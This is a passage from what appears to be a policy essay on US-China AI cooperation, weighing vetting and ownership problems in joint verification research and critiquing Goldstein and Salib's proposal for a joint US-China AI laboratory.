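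The ISTC wanted people with past weapons experience, but in AI the concern is participants who work on military systems now and will return to them after the project. If a Chinese participant spent 60 days in Switzerland and the rest of the year on targeting software, vetting and the contract might both miss the military work. American participants with Pentagon contracts would raise the same worry in Beijing.

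Choosing a suitable research topic probably protects both sides better than investigating the participants. A method for measuring electricity use would hardly help a missile designer, so it matters less if one joins the project. A project on making AI agents more reliable would lack this protection, because its results could directly improve a military system.

Private ownership is a harder problem. Russia could promise access to its institutes because the state controlled them. American companies own the strongest American models, and Washington would need their consent, or a new law, to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A project on an open model avoids this problem, but it leaves a gap between what researchers test and what governments most want to measure. A method that works on 256 processors might fail on 100,000, with many jobs running at once and secrets on every machine.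 A company could narrow the gap by lending an older cluster that holds no valuable models.

The old contract's penalties also depended on the institute having something to give back. A funder could reclaim a spectrometer, but software and research results are so easy to copy that returning one copy achieves nothing. This is mostly an advantage for this project, because each country needs the other to have the same measuring method, and publishing it gives neither an exclusive benefit. But easy copying is also a reason not to bring an unreleased model to the site, since a leak would be permanent.

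### The proposal for a joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) go much further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposing that both governments back a single laboratory and make it the best in the world. The lab would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and hire the top researchers at the highest salaries. The governments would channel their AI investment into the lab, which would develop one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

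Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI race is dangerous because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage may attack before that happens. Disarmament is unattractive because the same models could cure diseases and create wealth. The United States could share its models with China without losing its own copies, but either country could promise to share while keeping a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory solves this problem because, as long as it leads the world, each country knows that it already has the best model.

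The weak point is the condition that the joint laboratory must lead, because each country's researchers could take everything they learned there to a secret national laboratory and add improvements of their own. The secret laboratory would then be ahead almost by definition. Training a new frontier model would take an enormous data centre, which the other country might detect, but improving a copy of the joint model could take far less computing, and the search for hidden sites is least reliable at that scale.

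An equal division of computing power would be difficult to arrange and to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and attributed only about 1.1 million of them to China, though several million more belonged to smaller or unknown owners. The United States would have to let China acquire a huge number of the chips it now restricts, or stop using many of its own. Each government would then need to know how many chips the other had and what they were running, and existing methods cannot establish that for a whole country.

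The leading country would also give up the most. American officials who regard their country's lead as its best defence would be exchanging it for a promise of parity. Goldstein and Salib would answer that the lead is itself dangerous, because a rival that fears defeat has a reason to strike first. That may be true, but a government that acted on this argument would accept a certain loss now to avoid a war that might never happen.

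Large joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on course to overtake it. A fusion reactor is still useful if it is late, but a joint AI laboratory that fell behind a private company would lose its main purpose, because neither government could then be sure that it had the best model.

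Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be more careful about safety than two racing competitors would be. Ending the race between the two governments would help, but the laboratory would still have to stay ahead of every other company in the world, so its managers would face much the same pressure to cut safety tests short.
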